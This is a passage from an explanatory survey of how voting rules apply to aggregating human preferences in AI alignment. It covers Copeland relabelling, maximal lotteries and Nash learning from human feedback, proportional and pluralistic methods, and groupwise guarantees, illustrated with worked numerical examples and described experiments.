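Saari also objects that pairwise totals lose information. Three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same totals as two who rank them ABC and CBA plus a third who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Risse concedes that this counts against simply stringing pairwise majorities together. For Kemeny's rule, he replies that we can ask voters for rankings, which Borda's rule needs anyway. This reply doesn't apply to RLHF, where annotators often give isolated comparisons and nobody can check whether their preferences are consistent. However, the Borda score in RLHF comes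 from the same pairwise totals, so the loss of information gives neither side an advantage.

Risse concludes that neither side has an argument that should convince the other, and that several rules can be reasonable in the same situation. If he is right, developers can't use social choice theory alone to choose between a broadly acceptable response and one that a majority prefers. They have to decide what they want the pooled judgement to represent.

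### Copeland's rule by relabelling

The theorem about Borda scores shows how to train a reward model on majority verdicts. Let M(a over b) be 1 if P(a over b) is above 1/2, 0 if it is below, and 1/2 for an exact tie. If developers replace P with M in the training penalty, the fitted scores follow the Borda scores of the new labels:

Borda score of a under M = (1/(m − 1)) × Σ M(a over b), summed over all other responses b

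= Copeland(a) / (m − 1)

The sum is the number of a's victories plus half the number of its ties, and dividing by m − 1 does not change the order. For the five people and three colours, the new scores are 1 for blue, 0.5 for red and 0 for green, so blue replaces red at the top.

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers on many prominent alignment projects already relabel their data this way because they treat dissenting labels as noise. That is sensible if the dissenters made mistakes, but if they have different values, the developers have changed the voting rule, perhaps without meaning to.

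Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose relabelling as a deliberate method. They prove that it satisfies Pareto optimality, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, and that it always ranks a response first if more than half of the annotators do. They suggest that standard RLHF works well in practice, despite lacking most of these properties, because developers usually collect at most one label per pair. Every proportion in the data is then 0 or 1, so relabelling would change nothing, and standard training already ranks the Condorcet winner of the dataset first.

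This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. Suppose developers ask one randomly chosen member of the five about each pair of colours. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, while red wins both with probability 0.4 × 1, or 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. The dataset's Condorcet winner is therefore red more often than blue, although blue is the Condorcet winner among the five people.

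If the developers repeated the exercise many times, each colour's average number of wins would be proportional to its Borda score. A network that generalises across many similar prompts learns from something close to this average, so collecting one label per pair may still produce Borda's rule. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency of standard RLHF "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labelling.

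Finding the population's majority preference takes several annotators per pair, and many more when opinion is almost evenly split. If 60% of the population prefers a to b, developers need about 65 annotators for a 95% chance that most of the sample also prefers a. If 51% prefers a, they need about 6,800. The main limitation Xiao and colleagues acknowledge is the need for more annotators and data.

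Majority labels also make the fitted scores grow without limit when there are no cycles. The Condorcet winner then wins every comparison in the relabelled data, so the training penalty has no minimum. Each option further down the ranking likewise wins every comparison with the options below it, so the gaps between scores all keep widening as long as training continues.

An extra penalty on large scores stops this growth without changing the order. Suppose developers add λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the penalty for the three colours, which counts each pair once. With λ = 0.1, blue ends up 1.76 above red, and red 1.76 above green. With λ = 0.01, both gaps are 3.39. The gaps are equal even though blue beat red by 3 to 2 and red beat green by 5 to 0. Their size depends on λ, which the developers chose, and it affects the language model's behaviour. If the KL constraint has τ = 1,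 policy training raises the probability of blue relative to red by a factor of about 6 when λ = 0.1 and about 30 when λ = 0.01.

These results assume that the reward model can give each response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes a variant called leximax Copeland for models that cannot.

### Ties, cycles and the size of majorities

Copeland's rule leaves the three responses in a simple cycle tied, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* finds that cycles are common. Ties can also occur in longer lists because the scores take only a few values.

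Alipour and Goyal break ties using an order of the candidates fixed in advance. This is simple, but it favours responses that come early in the order. A random draw treats all responses alike, but two training runs on the same data may then have different winners. A reward model gives tied responses equal scores, and policy training then leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. If annotators' votes tie responses a and b, and the reference model wrote a ten times as often as b, the trained model does too.

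Other Condorcet-consistent rules can often resolve a cycle by considering the size of each majority. Suppose 30 annotators rank three responses a > b > c, 25 rank them b > c > a, 30 rank them c > a > b, and 15 rank them b > a > c. Then 60 of the 100 prefer a to b, 70 prefer b to c, and 55 prefer c to a.

| Rule | What it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | The response with the most victories | Tie between a, b and c |
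| Kemeny | The ranking that agrees with the most votes | a, b, c, with 175 of the 300 votes |
| Maximin | The response whose worst result is least bad | a, which never gets less than 45% |
| Borda | The response with the best average result | b, with 0.55 to 0.525 for a |

Kemeny's rule and maximin both overrule the narrowest majority, the 55 annotators who prefer c to a. They too can produce a tie, for instance when all three majorities are equal. Risse does not count this as a failure, because a tie narrows the choice to a set of equally good outcomes, whereas a cycle of majority preferences by itself gives no recommendation.

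Kemeny's rule is hard to compute. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 16 candidates have about 21 trillion possible rankings. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case efficiently.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, developed an approximation that computers can find by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Like a reward model, it gives each candidate a score r, but it uses a different penalty. For each vote that prefers y⁺ to y⁻, the penalty is

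1 / (1 + exp((r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) / k))

where k sets how sharply the penalty changes when the scores cross. It is near 0 if the scores clearly agree with the vote and near 1 if they clearly disagree. The total is therefore a smoothed count of disagreements, and Kemeny's rule minimises the exact count. If the scores contradict a vote by a gap of 5, the usual penalty for reward models is about 5, but the soft Condorcet penalty with k = 1 is only 0.99, and it never exceeds 1. A minority whose votes the scores contradict by a wide margin therefore has less power to pull the scores away from the majority's order.

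Lanctot and colleagues prove that the Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets the highest soft Condorcet score. They show that Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first. They also tested their method on 865 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive. On average, it ordered between 0 and 4.3% of pairs differently from Kemeny's rule, depending on the test. In simulated tournaments, it came closer to the true ranking than several alternatives when at least 59% of the data was missing.

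The sparse-data result is encouraging for RLHF, where annotators see few of the possible pairs. But Lanctot and colleagues designed the method to rank a fixed list of AI agents, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses it for the same kind of task, treating each game as a voter. A reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen. The soft Condorcet penalty can also have several local minima, so gradient descent may stop at a ranking that is not the best.

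### Narrow and permanent majorities

Alipour and Goyal say the weakness of Copeland's rule is that it ignores the size of victories. Suppose 51 annotators rank four responses x, y, z, w and the other 49 rank them y, z, w, x. Copeland's rule selects x, which beats each of the others 51 to 49, although 49 people rank it last. Everyone ranks y first or second, and y beats z and w 100 to 0. The Borda scores are 0.83 for y and 0.51 for x. Kemeny's rule and maximin consider margins but also select x, because it is the Condorcet winner. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable therefore has to reject Condorcet consistency, not just Copeland's way of counting.

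A majoritarian can reply that y's easy victories over z and w are no evidence about the choice between x and y, where x has more supporters. This position is coherent, but it depends on knowing which side really has more supporters. If two of the 51 annotators switch to the other ranking, x goes from winning all three contests to losing all three, while its Borda score falls only from 0.51 to 0.49. Saari objects to similar jumps under Kemeny's rule, and Risse answers that any majority decision can turn on a few votes. That answer is fair for an election in which everybody votes, but annotators are a small sample of the people who will use the model, and a difference of two votes in a hundred could easily be chance.

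These examples do not show that Copeland's rule loses more welfare than Borda's in general. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound on distortion for both rules when annotators are noisy.

Permanent majorities are a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of annotators share one set of tastes, 40% share another, and the two groups disagree about every pair. The larger group wins every contest. After relabelling, the training data are the same as if the developers had never asked the smaller group. With ordinary labels, dissenters at least reduce the gap between the scores. For the college admissions chatbot, relabelling would remove the low-income students' answers from the data wherever richer customers outvoted them.

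Xiao and colleagues raise this concern with an example in which three voters prefer one response and two prefer another. Because a language model can vary its answers, they suggest producing the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%, which conflicts with strict majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) studies a family of methods with an adjustable trade-off between treating groups proportionally and selecting the Condorcet winner. Only the limiting case at the majority end satisfies pairwise majority consistency, so developers using this family have to give up that guarantee if they want to give minorities a proportional share.

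## The case for choosing at random between answers: maximal lotteries

Majority rule gives no clear answer when the majorities form a cycle. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, 60 prefer a to b, 70 prefer b to c, and 55 prefer c to a. Whichever response the developers select, most annotators would rather have a different one. Advocates of maximal lotteries conclude that the developers should instead train the model to produce all three, with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the majorities.

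The alternative is to break the cycle somewhere, and the votes may give no reason to choose one place over another. When all three majorities are the same size, Kemeny's rule, maximin and Borda's rule all end in a tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance variation in RLHF training would then probably give one response a slightly higher score, which policy training would turn into a strong bias. They argue that an even split represents such a population better than an arbitrary favourite does.

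### The margin game

The majority margin of response x over response y is

M(x, y) = P(x over y) − P(y over x)

It is positive if a majority prefers x, and M(y, x) is the same number with the opposite sign. These are the margins in the example:

| | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| b | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

Imagine a game in which two players each choose a response in secret, and the first player wins the margin of their response over the other player's. A negative margin is a loss. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice will lose to an opponent who notices, and the remedy is to choose at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that does not lose on average against any response y:

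Σ p(x) × M(x, y) ≥ 0, summed over all responses x

A randomly chosen annotator has at least an even chance of preferring a response drawn from the lottery to any given rival, counting a tie as half a win.

Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one always exists. Linear programming can find one efficiently even for long lists of responses, where Kemeny's rule becomes impractical.

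The maximal lottery chooses a Condorcet winner w with probability 1. Always choosing w cannot lose on average, because w has a positive margin over every other response. Any lottery that sometimes draws another response loses to an opponent who always chooses w, because they tie when the lottery draws w and the opponent wins on average when it draws anything else. In the example with five people and three colours, the maximal lottery therefore always chooses blue, as Copeland's rule does.

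### Solving a cycle by hand

In the cycle of a, b and c, no single response is safe, so the lottery has to mix all three. Its average margin against itself is zero, since the two sides are identical, and its margin against each response cannot be negative. With all three responses in the mixture, each of these margins must therefore be exactly zero:

- Against a: −0.2 × p(b) + 0.1 × p(c) = 0
- Against b: 0.2 × p(a) − 0.4 × p(c) = 0
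- Against c: −0.1 × p(a) + 0.4 × p(b) = 0

It follows that p(c) is twice p(b) and p(a) is four times p(b), so the probabilities are 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7.

| Response | Borda score | Copeland score | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.525 | 1 | 57% |
| b | 0.55 | 1 | 14% |
| c | 0.425 | 1 | 29% |

Borda's winner, b, is the least likely response in the lottery because, in a three-way cycle, the probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. b serves only as protection against an opponent who chooses c, and it beats c so heavily that a small share of b is enough. Oddly, if the majority for b over c grows from 70 to 80 and the other two majorities stay the same, b's probability falls from 14% to 11%, even though b gained votes.

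Small changes in the population can also matter more than supporters of the method suggest. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle produced by three types of people in nearly equal numbers. As the numbers shift slightly, the lottery's probabilities stay close to a third each, while the response with the highest reward changes suddenly. But the lottery changes smoothly only while the cycle lasts. If the share of people who prefer c to a falls from 55% towards 50%, the probability of a rises gradually to 67%. Once that share drops below 50%, a becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 100%.

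Even within a cycle, the probabilities depend on the ratios between margins, and small shifts in opinion can change these ratios sharply when the vote is nearly even. If three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, each has a probability of one third. If one majority grows to 52%, the probability of the response not in that comparison rises to one half. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies the method to comparisons of AI models, shows that the probabilities are similarly sensitive to the mix of users, even when no majority reverses. It proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case guarantee over a range of plausible mixes.

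### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can write too many different responses to list in a table, so Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed training the model to play the game. They call the method Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The first step is to train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. A preference model can represent a cycle because it does not have to give each response a single score. The second step is a game between two policies, in which each is trained to write the response that people prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium strategy in this game is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent pick either response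 with equal probability.

To approach the equilibrium, developers use self-play, in which the model competes against versions of itself. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents one such method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). The model generates several outputs, and the reward for each is the proportion of the others that it beats. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful outputs more common, and the process repeats. An output's reward therefore changes during training. If the model writes *a* more often, *c* earns a higher reward, because *c* beats *a*.

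In practice, developers add a KL penalty for both players, as in RLHF. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives a formula for the resulting equilibrium. The new probability of a response y is proportional to

old probability of y × exp(W(y)/τ)

where W(y) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from the new policy itself. The formula for RLHF is the same except that it has the reward r(y) in place of W(y). If the reference model writes a, b and c equally often, the equilibrium in the example changes with τ as follows:

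| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Close to 0 | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The penalty also weakens the guarantee for Condorcet winners. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model writes them equally often, and 51% of people prefer the first. The first response then has a probability of 52% when τ is 0.1, 73% when τ is 0.01 and almost 100% when τ is 0.001. Most theorems about NLHF apply to the last case, where the penalty is negligible.

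### The "Jackpot!" experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that maximal lotteries have three advantages over RLHF: they respect majorities, handle cycles in a principled way, and are robust to irrelevant alternatives. The first two follow from the margin game. The third relies on a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only one way of forming a collective preference treats everyone alike, respects unanimity and satisfies a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it ranks the maximal lottery first.

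This version of independence fixes the collective preference between a and b but not how often the model produces each. In the example, the lottery draws a four times as often as b, but if c is removed, it draws only a. A more limited guarantee is still useful in training. If an added response does not beat the lottery on average, the lottery remains maximal. A batch of poor samples therefore does not displace it, just as it would not displace a Condorcet winner.

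To test the claims, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each time sampling two colours and one person and recording which colour that person chose. They trained one copy using RLHF with a separate reward model and the other using SPO, both without a KL penalty.

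| Population | Result of RLHF | Result of SPO |
|---|---|---|
| The five people with red, blue and green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | One arbitrary colour (green) | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, but the test was easy because it used one prompt with at most three one-word answers. SPO used the actual vote shares in the dataset instead of a trained preference model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neural network would learn the majorities correctly from sparse comparisons. The researchers also made a tenth of each training batch a uniform sample of the colours to keep the model exploring. The cycle was symmetric, so the correct lottery was an even split, which a model with no preference among the colours would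 also produce. A cycle with unequal margins would have been a stronger test, because the model would have had to learn probabilities such as 57%, 14% and 29%.

### When the model mixes its answers

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, assuming no exact ties and a negligible KL penalty, the equilibrium contains more than one response if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. The mixture then has at least three responses. If a, b and c form a cycle but a fourth response beats all of them, the model always gives the fourth, so a cycle alone does not guarantee a mixture.

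The same paper argues that Condorcet winners are rare when there are many possible responses. If each annotator's ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model and no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists among n responses falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and nearly as 1/n with many annotators.

This result offers limited reassurance about diversity. All annotators in this model draw their rankings from the same distribution, so with enough of them the response with the highest utility would beat all the others. No response does so here because there are few annotators and many responses. A model that mixes its answers for this reason reflects sampling noise rather than lasting disagreement between people.

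When there is no Condorcet winner, developers can still ask the model to avoid clearly inferior responses. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it, and a method is Smith-consistent if it selects only from this set. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the French Revolution. No single summary is likely to beat every other possible text, but there might be a set of good summaries that each beat every text outside the set.

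When there are no exact ties, NLHF draws only from the Smith set. If a lottery sometimes drew from outside the set, an opponent could beat it on average by copying it but leaving those responses out. The two would be even whenever the lottery drew from inside the set, and the opponent would win on average whenever it drew from outside. The lottery need not use the whole set. In one example with four responses, three have a probability of one third each and the fourth has none, although it beats one of the three by two to one. The Smith set can also contain every response, in which case the guarantee doesn't exclude any.

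Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine what happens if the payoff is some function f of the pairwise preference probability. The function might be a deliberate choice or the result of errors in the preference model. They prove that the game selects every Condorcet winner exactly when

f(t) ≥ f(1/2) for t above 1/2, and f(t) < f(1/2) for t below 1/2

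This guarantee therefore holds even if a preference model gets the size of every majority wrong, as long as it gets each majority's direction right. If f is continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency also requires f(t) + f(1 − t) = 2f(1/2). In practice, the predicted chances of a beating b and of b beating a must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not ensure this.

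Payoffs that meet both conditions can still produce different lotteries. If the payoff is log(t/(1 − t)), the probabilities in the example are 58%, 14% and 28%, almost the same as before. If the payoff depends only on which response wins, each probability is one third. Smith consistency therefore does not determine how much the size of a majority should matter.

### Minorities, chance and unstable training

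Maximal lotteries don't help a minority when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a political question and 49% prefer its opposite, the lottery always gives the majority's answer. The method has the lowest possible worst-case distortion for this kind of data, but this guarantee covers average welfare, not each group's share.

Shi and colleagues ask whether a different payoff could make the model reproduce the spread of preferences, giving the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the target is to give each response with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. They prove that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences always makes this target the game's unique equilibrium. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses can do so, but for a language model this number is enormous and unknown.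 A modified form of RLHF can reach the target when the Bradley-Terry model holds, so the limitation is specific to the game.

The collapse to one answer also means that drawing more samples doesn't help. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider a system that shows each user several responses and lets them pick. If 51% of users prefer one of two answers, NLHF would show that answer every time. A model that wrote the two answers equally often would include a given user's favourite in 75% of pairs of responses. Cai and Zheng propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each player's response competes with those of all k others at once. If developers draw k samples from the equilibrium policy, there is at least a k/(k + 1) chance that a random user likes at least one of them as much as a single response from any given rival. That is two thirds for two samples and 90%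 for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. Users benefit only if they are willing to compare several answers.

When the lottery mixes, chance decides which answer a person sees. Two people who ask the same political question might get opposite replies, and neither would know why. The lottery's guarantee also applies only before the draw. Once the model has written a, 55 of the 100 annotators would prefer c. In a cycle, a majority prefers another answer whichever one a rule picks, and language models already vary their answers, so randomness is easy to defend for matters of taste. It is harder to defend on questions of fact, where a cycle may come from annotators' mistakes and the model would sometimes give a wrong answer by design.

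Finally, equilibrium training is harder than RLHF. For ten responses, a reward model computes ten scores, while a preference model compares 45 pairs. Training may also fail to converge. Suppose developers start with equal probabilities for a, b and c, set τ to 0.01, and fully optimise the model against its latest version in each round. After the first round, the model writes b 84% of the time. In later rounds it writes almost only a, then c, then b, and the cycle repeats.

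Vojnović proves that this kind of updating always converges if τ is above 1/2, but with such a strong penalty, no response's probability can rise relative to another's by more than a factor of about seven. Many other algorithms guarantee only that the average of all past versions approaches the equilibrium, and storing those versions takes a lot of storage for a large model. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current model and the initial one. They prove that the final version converges to the equilibrium with the KL penalty, but their proof covers policies that store a separate probability for each response, not neural networks.

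## The case for representing groups separately

With only two responses, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries all amount to majority voting, so a group with 49% of the votes can lose on every question. Supporters of pluralistic alignment, who want language models to reflect people's disagreements instead of settling them, conclude that a better voting rule is not enough, because the minority loses its influence as soon as developers choose a single winner.

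In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh call the result of fitting one reward model a "majoritarian compromise". Policy training can then amplify the majority's views and make answers less varied, an effect Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse in their survey.

Proportional representation is the usual remedy in elections to parliaments and committees. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) traces a line of research, beginning in 2017, that defines the idea precisely for committees. A language model has no seats to share out, but it answers the same question many times, can offer several answers at once, and can answer different people differently.

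Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers, steerable pluralism means answering from whichever perspective the user asks for, and distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as the population would. A model can match its annotators perfectly and still misrepresent its users, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a claim of pluralism is incomplete until developers state whose preferences define success.

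### Answers in proportion to their supporters

The simplest proportional method is to pick an annotator at random and give that person's favourite response. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. For the five people and three colours, it would produce red 40% of the time and blue 60%. However, it requires knowing everyone's first choice, which pairwise percentages do not always reveal.

In the earlier political example, 51 annotators ranked the answers A, B, D, C and 49 ranked them C, B, D, A, so the balanced answer B was nobody's favourite. A different population can split exactly the same way on every pair of answers even though B is the favourite of 49 people. In that population, 49 people rank the answers B, D, A, C, another 49 rank them C, A, B, D, and the remaining two rank them A, B, D, C.

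*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* presents a method, developed at MIT and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that works with upper limits instead. Everyone whose favourite is a prefers a to every rival. The share of such people therefore cannot exceed a's worst result:

u(a) = the smallest value of P(a over b) among all other responses b

The model then gives each response with probability

u(a) / (the sum of u over all responses)

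For the three colours, the limits are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. They add up to 1, so the method reproduces the true shares exactly. In the cycle with 100 annotators, the limits add up to 1.15:

| Response | Share who rank it first | Upper limit | Probability under this method | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 45% | 39% | 57% |
| b | 40% | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| c | 30% | 30% | 26% | 29% |

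No group gets less than 1/1.15, or 87%, of its proportional share. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing the true shares. In the political example, the guarantee falls to 67% because the data are consistent with B having many supporters, and A, B and C each get about a third.

The guarantee can become much weaker as the number of possible responses grows. The researchers prove that with M responses, no method that uses only pairwise percentages can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population. With 1,000 responses, that limit is 0.2 per cent of a group's share. The method therefore makes most sense when developers can sort responses into a few types.

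The researchers prove that their method satisfies four axioms. Moving a response up somebody's ranking never makes it less likely, and the method favours a response that everyone prefers. Each group's favourite gets a probability of at least a certain fraction of the group's share. A group that misreports its preferences cannot raise its favourite's probability above the midpoint between the group's true share and 100%. RLHF and NLHF both fail the last two axioms.

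Proportionality conflicts with Condorcet consistency because, in a 51–49 split, a Condorcet-consistent rule must give the smaller group nothing. The method lets developers adjust the balance between the two with a parameter, κ. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to u(a) × exp(κ × u(a)). For the three colours, blue has a probability of 60% when κ is 0 and 92% when κ is 10. As κ grows without limit, the method approaches maximin, which is Condorcet-consistent.

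An experiment measured this trade-off using 100,000 comparisons sampled from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The choices of RLHF and NLHF beat a randomly picked film 78% and 77% of the time, but both methods left at least one group with nothing. At κ = 0, the proportional method gave every group at least 49% of its share on average, but its win rate was 60%.

The results for language models are weaker. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to name favourite colours for 1,000 simulated people. At κ = 0, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. In a test on ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, the worst-served group's figure rose from 38% to 50% for differences in style, but only from 13% to 14% for differences in expertise. GPT-4.1 also sorted the answers into groups, and the researchers say its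 sorting errors blurred the results.

Answering in proportion to users' preferences has a drawback even when done perfectly. Suppose 80% of users prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and the model does not know who is asking. If it always gives the majority's answer, 80% of users get what they want. If it answers in proportion, only 68% do (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and members of the minority are still disappointed four times out of five. This loss may be acceptable for stories or images, where variety is valuable in itself, but it is harder to justify when each user needs one good answer.

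Proportionality also reproduces whatever preferences the population has, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that this may amplify existing social biases. If a tenth of annotators prefer a demeaning answer, a strictly proportional model gives that answer a tenth of the time.

### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve the disagreement at an earlier stage of training. They replace the single reward model with a small ensemble of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses a and b, the total weight of the reward models that score a above b equals the share of annotators who prefer a to b.

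Two reward models are enough to represent the five people's preferences among the three colours. One has a weight of 0.4 and ranks the colours red, green, blue, and the other has a weight of 0.6 and ranks them blue, red, green. Together they reproduce all three percentages, which no single set of scores could do. Developers can then train a separate policy on each reward model.

Halpern and colleagues measure an ensemble's error by taking the gap between the ensemble's split and the annotators' split on each pair, squaring it, and averaging over prompts and pairs. They prove that an ensemble can bring this error down to ε with a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε. This is because, if developers drew k annotators at random and gave each a perfect reward model, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 therefore has an error of 0.01 or less, regardless of population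 size. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points.

Finding a good ensemble is harder than proving that one exists. Even for a single prompt with known percentages, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard. Halpern and colleagues therefore build theirs one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who preferred each response, without first converting the votes into a majority verdict.
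2. Calculate how far the ensemble's split still is from the annotators' split on every pair.
3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors and add it to the ensemble.
4. Readjust all the weights, and repeat until the error stops falling.

Tests of this procedure used four datasets with several votes per pair, three from human annotators and one from model-generated scores. Each reward model started from the language model Llama 3 8B. On prompts held out from training, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six.

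This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because Halpern and colleagues treat a single reward model as giving all its weight to whichever response it scores higher. Even a perfect model therefore cannot match any split vote, and for the three colours its error is at least 0.107. But a standard reward model also predicts percentages, and the predictions from the earlier example (58%, 82% and 78%) have an error of only 0.032. Halpern and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that the order of the scores largely determines what policy training does. They found clear differences in how the reward models ranked sampled answers, but did not train a full policy on each model.

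A calibrated ensemble could contain a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that reward models far out of line with the population can hold only limited weight, and that developers can remove them with a limited loss of calibration. But the result offers little protection where people disagree most. One version limits the weight of reward models that disagree with a random annotator more than three times as often as the best possible model does. In one of the datasets, the average pair splits annotators 63 to 37, so even the best model disagrees with them at least 37% of the time. Three times that is over 100%, so no reward model could count as extreme.

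An ensemble calibrated on pairs can also get the split among first choices wrong. For the political question, it could match every pairwise percentage and still give 49% of its weight to reward models that put B first. Separate percentages also don't show which opinions the same people hold, so a reward model in the ensemble might combine views on two topics that no actual person holds together.

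Developers can use the ensemble for each of the three kinds of pluralism by showing answers from all the policies, picking the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or drawing a policy at random according to the weights. With a random draw, as with any proportional answer, most members of a small group will get another group's policy. Developers need some information about the user to avoid this.

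### One policy for many named groups

Chatbot companies often have information about which groups a user belongs to, from account settings, custom instructions or stored memories. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information in a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). Developers name the groups in advance, and the trained policy's mix of responses depends on the user's groups.

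If the groups did not overlap, developers could run NLHF on each one separately. But someone over 45 who works from home belongs to two groups, which may want different answers. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group can require up to 2^K training problems for K groups, or up to 1,024 for ten groups, many with hardly any data.

GLHF avoids this by keeping one lottery and one weight for each group. When a user arrives during training, the algorithm blends the lotteries of all the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with higher weights. The user then makes a single comparison, between a response drawn from the blend and another chosen at random. In each of the user's groups, the lottery shifts towards the winner and away from the loser, and the group's weight rises if its own lottery did better than the blend. The final policy is the average of all the blends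 used during training.

The guarantee extends the idea of a maximal lottery to every group at once. No fixed lottery can beat the policy by more than a small margin among the members of any named group. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training users from the group, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs 50 times as much total data to reach the same margin as one that makes up half. Adding more groups has little effect on the margin, because their number enters the bound only through its logarithm.

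If each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, the worst-case distortion bound that NLHF guarantees only for the whole population also holds for every group. The bound improves when a group's members have similar tastes, and distortion approaches 1 if nearly all of them share a favourite that the KL constraint allows.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated all four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups and used the rest for training and testing. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with low to middling coffee expertise, people with children, and people who work from home. The algorithms received one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee won. The researchers then measured welfare using the ratings of people held out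 from training.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| All four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more welfare. Both methods that learned one mixture for everybody did worse on this measure than serving the coffees at random. They raised the population's average welfare but lowered it in several groups. With six groups, GLHF reduced distortion in all of them, including the one that contained everyone.

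In a second study, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Here choosing an answer at random did much worse, at 1.74, because two of the six answers were false.

Brodkey and colleagues describe both studies as exploratory. They chose the groups after exploring the coffee data, and they deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. Such groups have the most to gain from separate treatment. The advantage over random coffees also disappeared in some tests with very noisy comparisons. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than generating text, so the studies support the theory without showing that the method works for a full language model.

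The guarantee covers only the groups that developers name, and it can be misleading if the whole population is not one of them. Suppose three people all prefer the same answer, one group contains the first and second person, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives only the second person that answer satisfies half of each group but only a third of the population. Including the whole population as a group, as in the coffee study, extends the guarantee to everyone taken together.

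### A jury for each answer

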